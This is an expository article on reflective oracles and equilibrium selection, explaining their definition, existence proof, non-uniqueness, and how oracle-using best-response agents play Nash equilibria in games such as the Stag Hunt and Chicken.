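# Equilibrium selection and non-uniqueness among reflective oracles

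## What are reflective oracles, and what is equilibrium selection?

A reflective oracle is an imaginary, mathematically idealised device that answers questions about computer programs, including programs that consult the same device. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced it in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) to repair a gap in the foundations of game theory, the study of decisions in which each person's result also depends on what the others decide. An equilibrium of a game is a combination of choices that no single player has a reason to depart from. Many games have several equilibria, and equilibrium selection is the question of which one the players end up playing. Agents that reason with a reflective oracle play an equilibrium against each other, and the oracle they use determines which one.

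### Two programs that can read each other's code

The gap shows up in a very simple game. In Matching Pennies two players each choose heads or tails. If the choices match, the first player wins a dollar; if they differ, the second player wins. Suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and that each has the other's source code. (Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, implies that such a pair of programs can exist.)

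Neither program uses randomness, so each plays either heads or tails with certainty. Suppose the first plays heads. The second predicts this and plays tails to win. But the first predicts that in turn and plays tails, which contradicts the assumption. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction, so two such programs cannot both predict each other perfectly and both respond in the best way.

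If each program tries to predict the other by running its code, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, so neither ever makes a move. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the economist Ken Binmore, who says that a universal machine can predict its opponents, but cannot do so perfectly while also taking part in the game. A halting oracle, a black box that determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop, does not help either. A program with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program, but here the opponent has one too, and the oracle cannot in general determine what such a program will do.

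Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise. If each player tosses a fair coin, neither can do better by doing anything else. But the theorist then has to treat players as special objects and list them at the outset, although in the real world a player is a physical thing like any other. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted to avoid the contradiction in the same way for programs that are an ordinary part of their surroundings. Benya Fallenstein had made a first attempt in *Topological truth predicates* (2014), which used the language of set theory and a "truth predicate" with values anywhere between 0 and 1. In a comment on that post, Christiano suggested a version with programs and oracles, which he had discussed with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2013 and then worked out with Taylor.

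### The definition

An oracle machine is a program that can do two things beyond ordinary computation: it can flip a coin with any rational probability of heads, and it can put questions to an oracle, written O. Each question is a pair (M, p), where M is an oracle machine and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. It asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. The pair counts as a query if M, run with O, stops with probability 1 and returns either 0 or 1. The oracle replies 1 for yes and 0 for no, and its reply may be random. It is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

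- if M, run with O, returns 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty;
- if M, run with O, returns 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

When the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may reply 0, reply 1, or choose between them at random. A reply of 1 therefore guarantees only that the probability is at least p, and a reply of 0 only that it is at most p.

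Consider a machine M that flips a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads and returns 1 on heads. If a program asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p, a reflective oracle must reply 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0.8, but may give any reply at p = 0.7. The program can narrow down the probability by asking again with different thresholds. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) does this with a binary search. Each reply halves the range in which the probability can lie, and the search converges on the right value even if a threshold equals it exactly and the reply is random. The program never has to run M, so the infinite loop does not arise.

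Replies to separate calls are statistically independent, even when a program asks the same question twice. A table listing the probability of replying 1 to each question therefore describes an oracle completely. Independence also prevents one player from using the oracle to learn another's random choice. If the oracle repeated its replies, the second player in Matching Pennies could ask the same question the first player was using to choose a move, get the same answer, and win every time.

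The definition would be useless if some program could force the oracle into a false reply. The obvious candidate is a version of the liar paradox, the machine

M = 1 − O(M, 1/2),

which asks the oracle whether it will itself return 1 more often than not, and then returns the opposite of the reply. Let x be the probability that the oracle replies 1. Then M returns 1 with probability 1 − x. There are three cases:

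- If 1 − x is greater than 1/2, the oracle must reply 1 with certainty, so x = 1. But then 1 − x = 0, which is not greater than 1/2.
- If 1 − x is less than 1/2, the oracle must reply 0 with certainty, so x = 0. But then 1 − x = 1, which is not less than 1/2.
- If 1 − x equals 1/2, the oracle may reply as it likes, and x = 1/2 is consistent.

So the oracle replies 0 or 1 with equal probability, and M returns 1 with probability one half. Wyeth and colleagues note that every reflective oracle has to treat this machine in the same way. At any other threshold, the oracle's reply correctly reflects M's probability of returning 1. For example, it replies 1 to (M, 0.49) and 0 to (M, 0.51).

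A slightly more complicated liar asks the oracle the question about itself twice and returns 1 only if both replies are 0. Because the replies are independent, it returns 1 with probability (1 − x)². By the same reasoning as before, this probability must equal 1/2, so x = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. Making more calls changes the value of x but not the argument.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

A reflective oracle has to handle infinitely many machines, not just two liars, and these machines can ask it about each other in circles of any length. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists. They also prove the stronger result that, for any oracle and any set of queries, there is another oracle that meets the two conditions on every query in the set and gives the first oracle's answers, right or wrong, to all other queries.

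The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Given any table of reply probabilities, each machine returns 1 with a definite probability when run with an oracle that follows the table. A new table accurately describes this behaviour if its entry is 1 where the machine's probability is above the threshold, 0 where it is below, and any number from 0 to 1 where the two are equal. The new table describes machines that used the old one, so in general it does not accurately describe machines that use the new one. The proof needs a fixed point, which is a table that accurately describes the machines that use it.

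For the liar machine, this can be drawn as a graph with the old entry x on the horizontal axis and the truthful new entry on the vertical axis. The graph is flat at height 1 until x = 1/2, where it drops vertically to 0 and stays there. A fixed point is a point where the graph meets the diagonal, which happens here halfway down the drop. The vertical segment exists because the oracle can answer at random in a tie. If it had to answer a definite 0 or 1, the segment would be missing and the diagonal would pass through the gap, leaving no fixed point.

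By Kakutani's theorem, such a meeting point exists, in any number of dimensions, for a function that assigns a set of points to each point if the following conditions hold. The points must come from a set that is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and convex (it contains everything that lies between any two of its members). Each assigned set must be non-empty and convex. The function must also have a closed graph, which means that if a sequence of points converges to x, and a sequence of members of their respective assigned sets converges to y, then y belongs to the set assigned to x. A function that has a closed graph and assigns non-empty convex sets is called a Kakutani map.

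The tables meet the theorem's conditions. Every entry has at least one truthful value, and its truthful values are either a single number or the whole interval from 0 to 1, both of which are convex. The condition on limits holds because if a machine's probability is above the threshold in the limit, it must be above the threshold from some stage onwards, so the truthful entries from that stage are already 1. Because the table has infinitely many entries, Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem, as Fallenstein had done a year earlier. The theorem gives no method for finding a fixed point and does not guarantee that there is only one. In fact, there are infinitely many reflective oracles.

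The same proof covers machines that may run forever, but the second condition has to be weaker for them. The oracle is required to reply 0 only when the probability that M does not return 0, which includes running forever, is less than p. If a machine returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must reply 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5. Neither condition constrains its reply for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.5.

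### Strategies, equilibria and the problem of choosing one

Here, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a probability distribution over one player's actions. A pure strategy puts all the probability on a single action, and a mixed strategy spreads it over several. Players choose independently and care about their expected payoff.

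A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin. A player who randomises between two actions in equilibrium must expect the same payoff from both, because otherwise they would do better to drop the worse one, and this makes mixed equilibria easy to calculate. John Nash showed in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, and textbook proofs use the same kind of fixed-point theorem as the existence proof for reflective oracles. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, call the Nash equilibrium the default solution concept of game theory. But Nash's proof does not show how players would arrive at an equilibrium, and they argue that no process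 of gradual adjustment with a few modest properties can be relied on to take players to one in every game.

An action is dominated if another action gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. A dominated action has zero probability in every Nash equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto-efficient within a stated set of outcomes if no other outcome in the set is better for one player without being worse for another. Pareto efficiency doesn't measure fairness, and a Nash equilibrium need not be Pareto-efficient.

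The definition of Nash equilibrium determines whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium. When a game has several equilibria, the definition gives no reason to expect one rather than another, so something else has to select among them, such as a convention, a shared history or a further principle of rationality. In a 2014 reply to a reader, Fallenstein said that for agents of this kind the question of which equilibrium they play "gets outsourced to the oracle".

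### Three games

Equilibrium selection matters more in some games than in others. In the table, "first action" means cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, hunting stag in the Stag Hunt and swerving in Chicken. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| Game | Both take the first action | Only player 1 does | Only player 2 does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
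| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Let p and q now stand for the probabilities that player 1 and player 2 cooperate. Player 1's expected payoff is then 2q − p, and player 2's is 2p − q. Each player does best by defecting whatever the other does, so cooperation is a dominated action. Mutual defection, with a payoff of 0 for each, is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, which leaves no selection to make. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 1 each. As long as p and q are both below 1, raising both by the same amount benefits both players, so the efficient outcomes are those in which at least one player cooperates for certain. They include the lopsided outcome in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 always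 defects, with payoffs of −1 and 2.

The Stag Hunt comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, while a hare within reach tempts them away. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives the payoffs used here: a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of a stag is worth 4, and hunting stag alone brings nothing. If the other player hunts stag with probability s, hunting stag is worth 4s on average, against 3 for hare. Stag is therefore better when s is above 3/4, hare is better when s is below 3/4, and the two are equal when s is exactly 3/4. The game has three equilibria, in which both players hunt stag with probability 0, 3/4 or 1, and each player's expected payoffs are 3, 3 and 4 respectively.

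Both players prefer the stag equilibrium, which is the only efficient outcome of the game, but it is also the risky one. Skyrms points out that a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare will hunt hare, since an even chance of 4 is worth only 2, less than the hare. To move from the hare equilibrium to the stag equilibrium, each player must change their mind about what the other will do, and he finds that game theory based on rational choice offers no explanation of how that would happen.

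In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who swerves gets 2 whatever the other does. A driver who goes straight gets 3 if the other swerves and 0 if they crash. If the other driver swerves with probability w, going straight has an expected payoff of 3w, which equals 2 when w = 2/3. So there is a mixed equilibrium in which each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 2, and they crash one time in nine. There are also two pure equilibria, in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Both are efficient, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. Moving from the mixed equilibrium to either pure one would raise one driver's expected payoff from 2 to 3 and leave the other's at 2.

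## How many reflective oracles are there?

There are exactly as many reflective oracles as real numbers, a size of infinity called the continuum. This is more than the number of whole numbers, and therefore more than the number of programs, which can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Reflective oracles can differ in how they handle ties, programs that query the oracle about themselves, and programs that may run forever.

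### Ties

Let F be a program that flips a fair coin and returns 1 on heads. F never consults the oracle, so it returns 1 with probability 1/2 whichever oracle is in use. This probability equals the threshold in the query (F, 1/2), so the oracle may return 1 with any probability from 0 to 1.

The choice of oracle can change a program's output, depending on how the program uses the reply. A program that queries the oracle once on (F, 1/2) and returns the reply returns 1 with probability 0.2 under one oracle and 0.9 under another. But a program that finds F's probability by binary search gets 1/2 under both, because the search converges to that value regardless of the reply at the tie.

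### Programs that ask about themselves

The liar machine returns the opposite of the oracle's reply, and only a reply probability of 1/2 is consistent with that. A machine that returns the reply unchanged leaves the oracle a choice:

M = O(M, 1/2).

Let x be the probability that the oracle replies 1. Then M also returns 1 with probability x.

- If x is greater than 1/2, the oracle must reply 1 with certainty, so x = 1. This is consistent, because M then always returns 1.
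- If x is less than 1/2, the oracle must reply 0 with certainty, so x = 0. This is consistent too, because M then always returns 0.
- If x equals 1/2, there is a tie, and x = 1/2 is consistent.

The only possible values are therefore 0, 1/2 and 1. On the graph from the existence proof, the truthful entry is now 0 until x = 1/2, where it rises vertically to 1 and stays there. The graph meets the diagonal at these three values, whereas the liar's graph meets it once.

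The tie at x = 1/2 depends on the oracle's reply, unlike the tie for the fair coin F, where the reply has no effect on F and any reply will do. If the oracle raised its probability of replying 1 to (M, 1/2) from 0.5 to 0.6, M would return 1 with probability 0.6, and there would no longer be a tie.

Other machines that query the oracle about themselves at threshold 1/2 allow different sets of possibilities. The table includes the liar and the fair coin for comparison.

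| What the machine returns | Probability of returning 1 | Possible values of x |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite of the reply | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| 1 if two separate replies differ, otherwise 0 | 2x(1 − x) | 0, 1/2 |
| The reply | x | 0, 1/2, 1 |
| 1 if two separate replies are both 1, otherwise 0 | x² | 0, 1/√2, 1 |
| The result of a fair coin, without asking | 1/2 | anything from 0 to 1 |

### Programs that may never stop

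For a machine that may run forever, the reflection conditions leave a gap, a range of thresholds at which they do not constrain the oracle's reply. The gap is as wide as the machine's probability of running forever. In the earlier example, that probability was 0.2 and the gap went from 0.3 to 0.5. A machine that always runs forever has a gap from 0 to 1, so the conditions never constrain the oracle's replies about it.

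Two conventions exist for what the oracle may do inside the gap. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, let it reply in any way at each threshold separately, so it could reply 0 at 0.35 and 1 at 0.45. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses a stricter convention that requires the oracle to have a single cut-off q for each machine. The oracle replies 1 at every threshold below q and 0 at every threshold above it, and may randomise only at q. In the example, q can be any number from 0.3 to 0.5. The existence proof yields oracles of the stricter kind, because it gives each machine one number and derives the replies at all thresholds from it.

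An oracle with such cut-offs treats every machine as if it always stopped and returned 1 with probability q. Kusum calls this the completion of the machine. It divides the probability of running forever between the two possible results, and the oracle sets the proportions. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the oracle need not treat machines with the same behaviour alike. For example, it may give two programs that both run forever cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9.

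### Counting them

The count relies on the stronger form of the existence theorem, part (ii) in Fallenstein and colleagues' statement. If we fix some of the replies in advance, this form guarantees that correct replies exist for the set R of remaining queries.

The proof is the fixed-point argument for the existence of a reflective oracle, except that the function that turns an old table into a new one always gives each entry outside R the value chosen in advance. A single value is a non-empty convex set, and a constant satisfies the condition on limits, so Kakutani's theorem still applies. At the fixed point, the entries in R correctly describe machines that use the whole table, including the entries chosen in advance.

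Part (ii) does not guarantee that the replies chosen in advance are correct. Suppose the reply to the liar's question about itself is set to 1. The liar then always returns 0. The theorem supplies an oracle that answers every other query correctly. For example, it replies 0 when asked whether the liar returns 1 with probability greater than 0.3. But the chosen reply, at threshold 1/2, is false, so the oracle is not reflective. Anyone who uses part (ii) to build a reflective oracle has to check the chosen replies separately.

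The machine M = O(M, 1/2) passes this check. Adding n useless lines to its program gives a copy Mₙ, for each n ≥ 1. Each copy queries the oracle about its own program text, so the copies make different queries. Given any infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, we can fix the reply to (Mₙ, 1/2) as the n-th digit for every n and let R contain all other queries. Part (ii) then gives an oracle with these replies that is correct on R. It is also correct about the copies, because each copy always returns the reply it receives, so the oracle is reflective.

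Different sequences give different oracles, and there are continuum many infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, so there are at least that many reflective oracles. There cannot be more, because any oracle, reflective or not, can be encoded as a single infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Each pair (M, p) is a finite piece of text, so one can number all the pairs, and an oracle is a table that assigns each pair a number from 0 to 1. Each of these numbers can be written as an infinite string of binary digits, and one can interleave the strings into a single string from which the whole table can be recovered.

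The fair coin alone gives the same lower bound, because the reply probability for (F, 1/2) can be any real number from 0 to 1. But the copies show that there are many oracles even without arbitrary replies to ties. If two oracles are built from different sequences, at least one program always returns 1 with one oracle and always returns 0 with the other, and each oracle's replies about that program are correct.

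### Mixtures of reflective oracles

The set of reflective oracles is not convex, because a mixture of two members can fall outside it. For example, suppose M always returns 0 under one reflective oracle and always returns 1 under another. If we mix their tables entry by entry, giving the second oracle a weight w strictly between 0 and 1, M returns 1 with probability w.

When the question is whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p, where 0 < p < w, the correct reply is 1 with certainty. But the first oracle replies 0 and the second replies 1, so the mixed table gives the reply 1 only with probability w. No mixture of the two is therefore reflective. Even the half-and-half mixture, which has a consistent entry for (M, 1/2) because 1/2 is one of the three possible values, gives the wrong reply probability for (M, 0.3).

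Nash equilibria have the same feature. In the Stag Hunt, both players can hunt stag with probability 0, 3/4 or 1 in equilibrium, but not with any probability in between.

The gaps make it harder to choose an oracle by a smooth rule. Suppose a program returns the oracle's reply to a query about this program, at threshold 1/2, with probability 0.4, and otherwise flips a coin that gives 1 with probability b. If the oracle replies 1 with probability x, the program returns 1 with probability 0.4x + 0.6b. At b = 0 this is at most 0.4, so x has to be 0. At b = 1 it is at least 0.6, so x has to be 1. For b from 1/6 to 5/6, x can be 0, 1 or 1.25 − 1.5b. The third solution falls from 1 to 0 as b rises, so it cannot provide a continuous path from x = 0 at low b to x = 1 at high b. Any rule that picks a value of x for every b must therefore jump somewhere from 1/6 to 5/6, and at the jump a tiny change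 in the program makes a large difference to the oracle's reply.

Mixing the tables is different from tossing a coin once and using the chosen oracle throughout. The single coin toss makes replies to different questions dependent, which the definition of a reflective oracle does not allow. A version of the definition that allows this dependence does give a convex set.

### Oracles that carry extra information

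The digits chosen for the copies of M can be any binary sequence. For example, the n-th digit can be 1 if the n-th ordinary program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. No ordinary program can compute this sequence, but a program with the resulting oracle can find the n-th digit by querying the oracle on (Mₙ, 1/2), so some reflective oracles solve the halting problem.

Leike and colleagues prove that no single program decides halting correctly under every reflective oracle. Their conclusion that reflective oracles cannot serve as halting oracles seems to conflict with the result above, but their theorem does not, because a program that reads the digits works only with an oracle that contains the right digits.

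Their proof uses the fact that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. An ordinary program can approximate the reply probabilities of such an oracle with guesses that converge on the right values, though there is in general no way to tell how close the latest guess is. Suppose that a limit-computable reflective oracle also gave reliable answers to halting questions. Whether the guesses will ever again move by more than a given amount is a halting question, so a program could calculate how likely the oracle is to reply 1 to a question without asking that question. The program could do this for the oracle's reply about the program itself, then return the less likely answer, with no randomness. Because the program's result is certain, a reflective oracle's reply about it would have to be certain too, but the program would return the opposite of that reply. So the oracle with the halting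 digits is not limit-computable.

In an appendix on what they call reflectivity on subsets, Wyeth and colleagues prove a more general result: any measure is computable relative to some reflective oracle. A measure here is a probability distribution over infinite sequences of bits, and there are measures that no ordinary program can compute. The construction has three steps:

1. Take a set of machines that ask the oracle only about members of the same set, and choose replies about them that meet the reflection conditions.
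2. Use part (ii) of the existence theorem to supply correct replies about all other machines. This does not change how the machines in the set behave, because they never ask about anything outside it. The replies about them are therefore still correct, and the whole oracle is reflective.
3. Let the set consist of programs that run forever without asking anything, one for each finite string of bits. The oracle may give each of them any cut-off. Choose as the cut-off for a string the probability, under the desired measure, that the next bit after that string is 1.

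A program with this oracle can recover each of these probabilities by binary search and generate the sequence bit by bit. Wyeth and colleagues compare the second step to extending any set of independent vectors to a basis in linear algebra.

No single reflective oracle makes every measure computable, because there are continuum many measures but only countably many programs to compute them. Limit-computable reflective oracles are rare for a similar reason. Each needs an ordinary program that approximates it, so there are only countably many of them.

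Wyeth and colleagues show that if an ordinary program can calculate a measure's probabilities to any requested precision, then a single program generates that measure under every reflective oracle. They leave open whether any other measures are computable under every reflective oracle.

### Which differences matter in a game

Most differences between oracles have no effect on a given game. What the players do depends only on the oracle's answers to their queries, to any queries made by the machines they ask about, and so on. Fallenstein and colleagues call a set of queries closed when it contains every query that the machines in it can make. Two oracles that agree on a closed set containing the players' queries lead to the same play.

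The closed set can be very small. Suppose that program A returns the oracle's reply to (B, 1/2), and program B returns its reply to (A, 1/2). The behavior of A and B depends only on these two entries. By the same reasoning as for M, the oracle must reply 1 to both questions with probability 0, to both with probability 1/2, or to both with probability 1. The continuum of reflective oracles therefore gives only three cases for these two programs. If B instead returns the opposite of the reply it gets, the programs play Matching Pennies, with A as the matching player and B as the mismatching player, and the only possibility is that both reply probabilities are 1/2.

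Which replies are relevant also depends on how the players work. Two programs could be written to hunt stag if the oracle replies 1 to (M₇, 1/2) and hare if it replies 0, and then an entry unrelated to the hunt would determine what they do. The best-response agents that Fallenstein and colleagues study instead use the oracle to find which of their own actions has the higher expected payoff, and take that action. Such an agent makes a fixed number of calls and always stops, so as long as the rest of the game also stops, the gap for machines that run forever is irrelevant.

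Self-reference and ties can still matter to best-response agents. They don't in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is always the better action, so play is the same under every reflective oracle. But suppose player 1 gets nothing whatever they do, and player 2, who has no choice to make, gets a dollar if player 1 takes the first action and nothing otherwise. Player 1's actions then always tie, so depending on the oracle, player 1 may take the first action with any probability from 0 to 1, and player 2's expected payoff can be anything from nothing to a dollar.

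## How does the oracle decide which Nash equilibrium is played?

A best-response agent asks the oracle only whether action 1 has a higher expected payoff than action 0, and takes the reply, 0 or 1, as its action. In a game, the correct answer depends on what the other players do, and they are asking the oracle the same kind of question. Several sets of answers can be correct, and each is a different Nash equilibrium.

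### Building the agent

Fallenstein and colleagues start from a program W that simulates the agent's whole environment, including the agent, and returns a description of what happened. W is an oracle machine, so the environment can contain other agents that use the oracle. If the agent is unsure which environment it is in, W draws a hypothesis at random, using the agent's probabilities, and runs it. In their example, W returns $20 if the agent chooses action 0 and $15 if it chooses action 1.

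To compare its actions, the agent needs a version of the world that takes its choice as an input. The program W_A(a) runs the same world but puts the action a wherever the agent's decision would take effect. If the agent were a robot, W_A(a) would overwrite the signal leaving its decision-making component and change nothing else. Everything the action does not cause stays the same, so the agent follows causal decision theory. In the actual world, a is whatever the agent A returns, so W = W_A(A).

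The agent also has a utility function u, a table that gives each outcome a rational number from 0 to 1. The limited range does not matter, because rescaling utilities does not change which action is better. The agent's goal is to take the action with the higher expected value of u(W_A(a)), and if the two are equal it may take either.

Estimating these values by running W_A(a) many times could lead to the endless mutual simulation described earlier. The oracle avoids this, but it only compares a probability with a threshold, so the agent has to turn its comparison of utilities into a question about a probability. It does this with the machine

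E = flip((u(W_A(1)) − u(W_A(0)) + 1)/2),

where flip(p) returns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. E runs the world once with each action and subtracts one utility from the other. The difference lies between −1 and 1, and adding 1 and halving the result gives a number between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. The difference may vary from run to run, but over all runs E returns 1 with probability (d + 1)/2, where d is the expected utility of action 1 minus that of action 0. This is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent is then simply

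A = O(E, 1/2).

In the example, let $20 have utility 1 and $15 have utility 3/4. Then d = −1/4 and E returns 1 with probability 3/8. This is below 1/2, so a reflective oracle returns 0, and the agent takes action 0 and gets $20.

Theorem 3.1 in Fallenstein and colleagues' paper states that A is certain to return a utility-maximising action if and only if the oracle is reflective on the query (E, 1/2), meaning that it meets the two reflection conditions there. The proof compares the two requirements case by case:

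- If d is above 0, maximising utility means returning 1 with certainty. E's probability is then above 1/2, so reflection also requires the reply 1 with certainty.
- If d is below 0, both requirements call for 0 with certainty.
- If d is 0, both actions are equally good and E's probability is exactly 1/2, so neither requirement restricts the reply.

The agent's action is the oracle's reply, so the two requirements are always the same. An agent with more than two actions can compare action 0 with action 1, then action 2 with the better of those, and so on.

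### From good choices to equilibria

The same construction works when the world contains several agents. Let W = F(A₁, …, Aₙ), where F takes the actions of n agents and returns an outcome. For player i, the program Wᵢ(a) is F with the action a in position i and the other players' programs in the remaining positions. Each player has a utility function uᵢ, a comparison machine Eᵢ built from Wᵢ and uᵢ as before, and the program Aᵢ = O(Eᵢ, 1/2).

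With two players, E₁ runs A₂, which queries the oracle about E₂, and E₂ runs A₁, which queries it about E₁. The recursion theorem allows programs to refer to each other this way. Every run halts because each agent queries the oracle about its comparison machine instead of running it.

Let sᵢ be the probability that the oracle replies 1 to the query (Eᵢ, 1/2), which is also the probability that player i takes action 1. By Theorem 4.1, the strategies s₁, …, sₙ form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on all n of these queries.

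*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) shows that a set of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when each player gives positive probability only to actions that are best against the other players' strategies. The proof uses this test. Player i's expected payoff from an action a against those strategies is the expected utility of Wᵢ(a), because Wᵢ(a) runs the other players' programs and their oracle calls have the same reply probabilities as in the actual game. The calls are also independent, as Nash's theory requires the players' choices to be. By Theorem 3.1, player i therefore passes the test exactly when the oracle is reflective on (Eᵢ, 1/2), and all the players pass it exactly when the oracle is reflective on all the queries.

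In Matching Pennies, action 1 is heads, and a player gets a utility of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. E₁ returns 1 with the probability that player 2 plays heads, and E₂ returns 1 with the probability that player 1 plays tails. Both reply probabilities must be 1/2, as in the earlier version of this game.

Because player 1 is indifferent at this equilibrium, Theorem 3.1 would allow any reply to player 1's question. But if the oracle replied 1 to it with probability 0.6, player 2 would do better by always playing tails, and player 1 would no longer be indifferent. In a mixed equilibrium, the condition from each player's question fixes the oracle's reply probability for the other player's question.

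### Every equilibrium has an oracle

Every reflective oracle makes best-response agents play some Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

For simplicity, suppose each player has two actions, and let s₁, …, sₙ be any equilibrium. Let F return the list of actions unchanged, so the utility tables alone assign the payoffs. We fix the oracle's reply probability for each (Eᵢ, 1/2) at sᵢ and use part (ii) of the existence theorem to supply correct replies to all other queries.

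The replies fixed in advance need a separate check, which Theorem 4.1 provides. The machines Eᵢ query the oracle only about each other, so the replies to other queries do not affect them. Since s₁, …, sₙ is an equilibrium, the oracle is also reflective on the machines' queries. This argument could fail if F queried the oracle about other things, because filling in the other replies might change the payoffs and therefore the set of equilibria.

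The construction also needs an oracle whose reply probabilities can be irrational. For example, Nash's simplified three-player poker game has whole-number payoffs and a single equilibrium, in which the first player opens on a high hand with probability (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.31.

### The Stag Hunt

Dividing the Stag Hunt's payoffs by 4 brings them into the range from 0 to 1, so a hare is worth 3/4, a shared stag 1 and a failed stag hunt nothing. Let action 1 be hunting stag. If the other player hunts stag with probability q, stag has an expected utility of q and hare has 3/4, so the comparison machine returns 1 with probability

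(q − 3/4 + 1)/2 = (q + 1/4)/2.

This passes 1/2 at q = 3/4. There are three consistent sets of answers:

| Probability that each player hunts stag | Probability that each comparison machine returns 1 | Reply that reflection requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 with certainty |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | any |
| 1 | 5/8 | 1 with certainty |

Under a reflective oracle, both players hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability 3/4. If player 2 hunts stag with probability above 3/4, the oracle must reply 1 to player 1, who then hunts stag for certain, and this forces the oracle to reply 1 to player 2 as well. A probability below 3/4 leads in the same way to both players hunting hare. If the probability is exactly 3/4, player 2 must be indifferent, which requires player 1 to hunt stag with probability 3/4 too. An oracle that made each player hunt stag half the time would not be reflective,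 because the comparison machines would then return 1 with probability 3/8 and the oracle would have to reply 0.

Suppose the oracle in use replies 0 to both hunters. Each then hunts hare, which is the best response because the other is also hunting hare. Each program compares only its own two actions, holding the other player's behaviour fixed, so neither compares the stag equilibrium with the hare equilibrium. The oracle's table of replies already determines how the other player behaves.

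### "Outsourced to the oracle"

A reader asked whether different solutions of the set-theoretic forerunner of reflective oracles correspond to different methods of equilibrium selection, and whether bargaining problems such as the ultimatum game are also left to the oracle. Fallenstein replied that the choice of equilibrium gets outsourced to the oracle.

In the ultimatum game one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects, and if the offer is rejected neither gets anything. Take a small version with $10, in which the proposer either offers an even split or tries to keep $8, and the responder decides in advance whether to reject the unequal offer. If the responder would reject it with probability r, trying to keep $8 is worth 8(1 − r) dollars on average, which is less than 5 when r is above 3/8. The responder loses by rejecting if there is any chance of the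 unequal offer, but if the proposer is certain to offer an even split, the responder's two actions tie. So there are two kinds of equilibrium:

- The proposer keeps $8 and the responder accepts.
- The proposer offers an even split, and the responder would have rejected the unequal offer with some probability from 3/8 to 1.

Some reflective oracles give the proposer $8 and others give $5. The agents do no bargaining beyond asking their one question each.

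The oracle's choice of equilibrium fills a gap that Wyeth and colleagues see in classical game theory. Game theorists usually assume that rational players will choose a Nash equilibrium, but it is unclear why players who start with beliefs about each other and update them should learn to play any particular one. Wyeth and colleagues describe a reflective oracle as selecting a "commonly-known fixed point" for beliefs that depend on each other. They use this to construct equilibria in games with infinitely many rounds, whereas Fallenstein and colleagues considered only games in which everyone moves once.

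Fallenstein would not quite call the solutions methods of equilibrium selection. In game theory, a selection method is a rule with a rationale, such as choosing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. If two rules pick the same equilibrium, the oracle gives the same replies, so we can't tell from the replies which rule was behind the choice, or whether there was one.

She also pointed out that each equilibrium corresponds to many solutions, because a solution contains information about many things besides the given game. For reflective oracles, there are continuum many, because fixing the replies to the two hunters at 1 does not further restrict the replies to the copies of M = O(M, 1/2).

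### One game, two programs

A reflective oracle answers queries about particular programs. Many different programs can represent the same game, so the oracle does not assign an equilibrium to the game itself.

Suppose we write a second copy of the Stag Hunt agents, adding a useless line to each comparison machine. The payoffs and the reasoning are unchanged, but the padded machines E₁* and E₂* have different program texts from E₁ and E₂, so queries about them are different queries. We set the oracle's replies to 1 for the original pair and 0 for the padded pair, and use part (ii) for all other queries. Each pair of replies is an equilibrium of the Stag Hunt, so by Theorem 4.1 the oracle is reflective on all four queries. Under this oracle, the original agents hunt stag and the padded agents hunt hare.

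With infinitely many padded versions, any pattern of stag and hare is possible. Dividing the payoffs by 8 instead of 4 also changes the program, so it can change the equilibrium too. The reflection conditions do not require the oracle to treat two descriptions of the same game alike, so anyone who wants this has to add it as a further condition.

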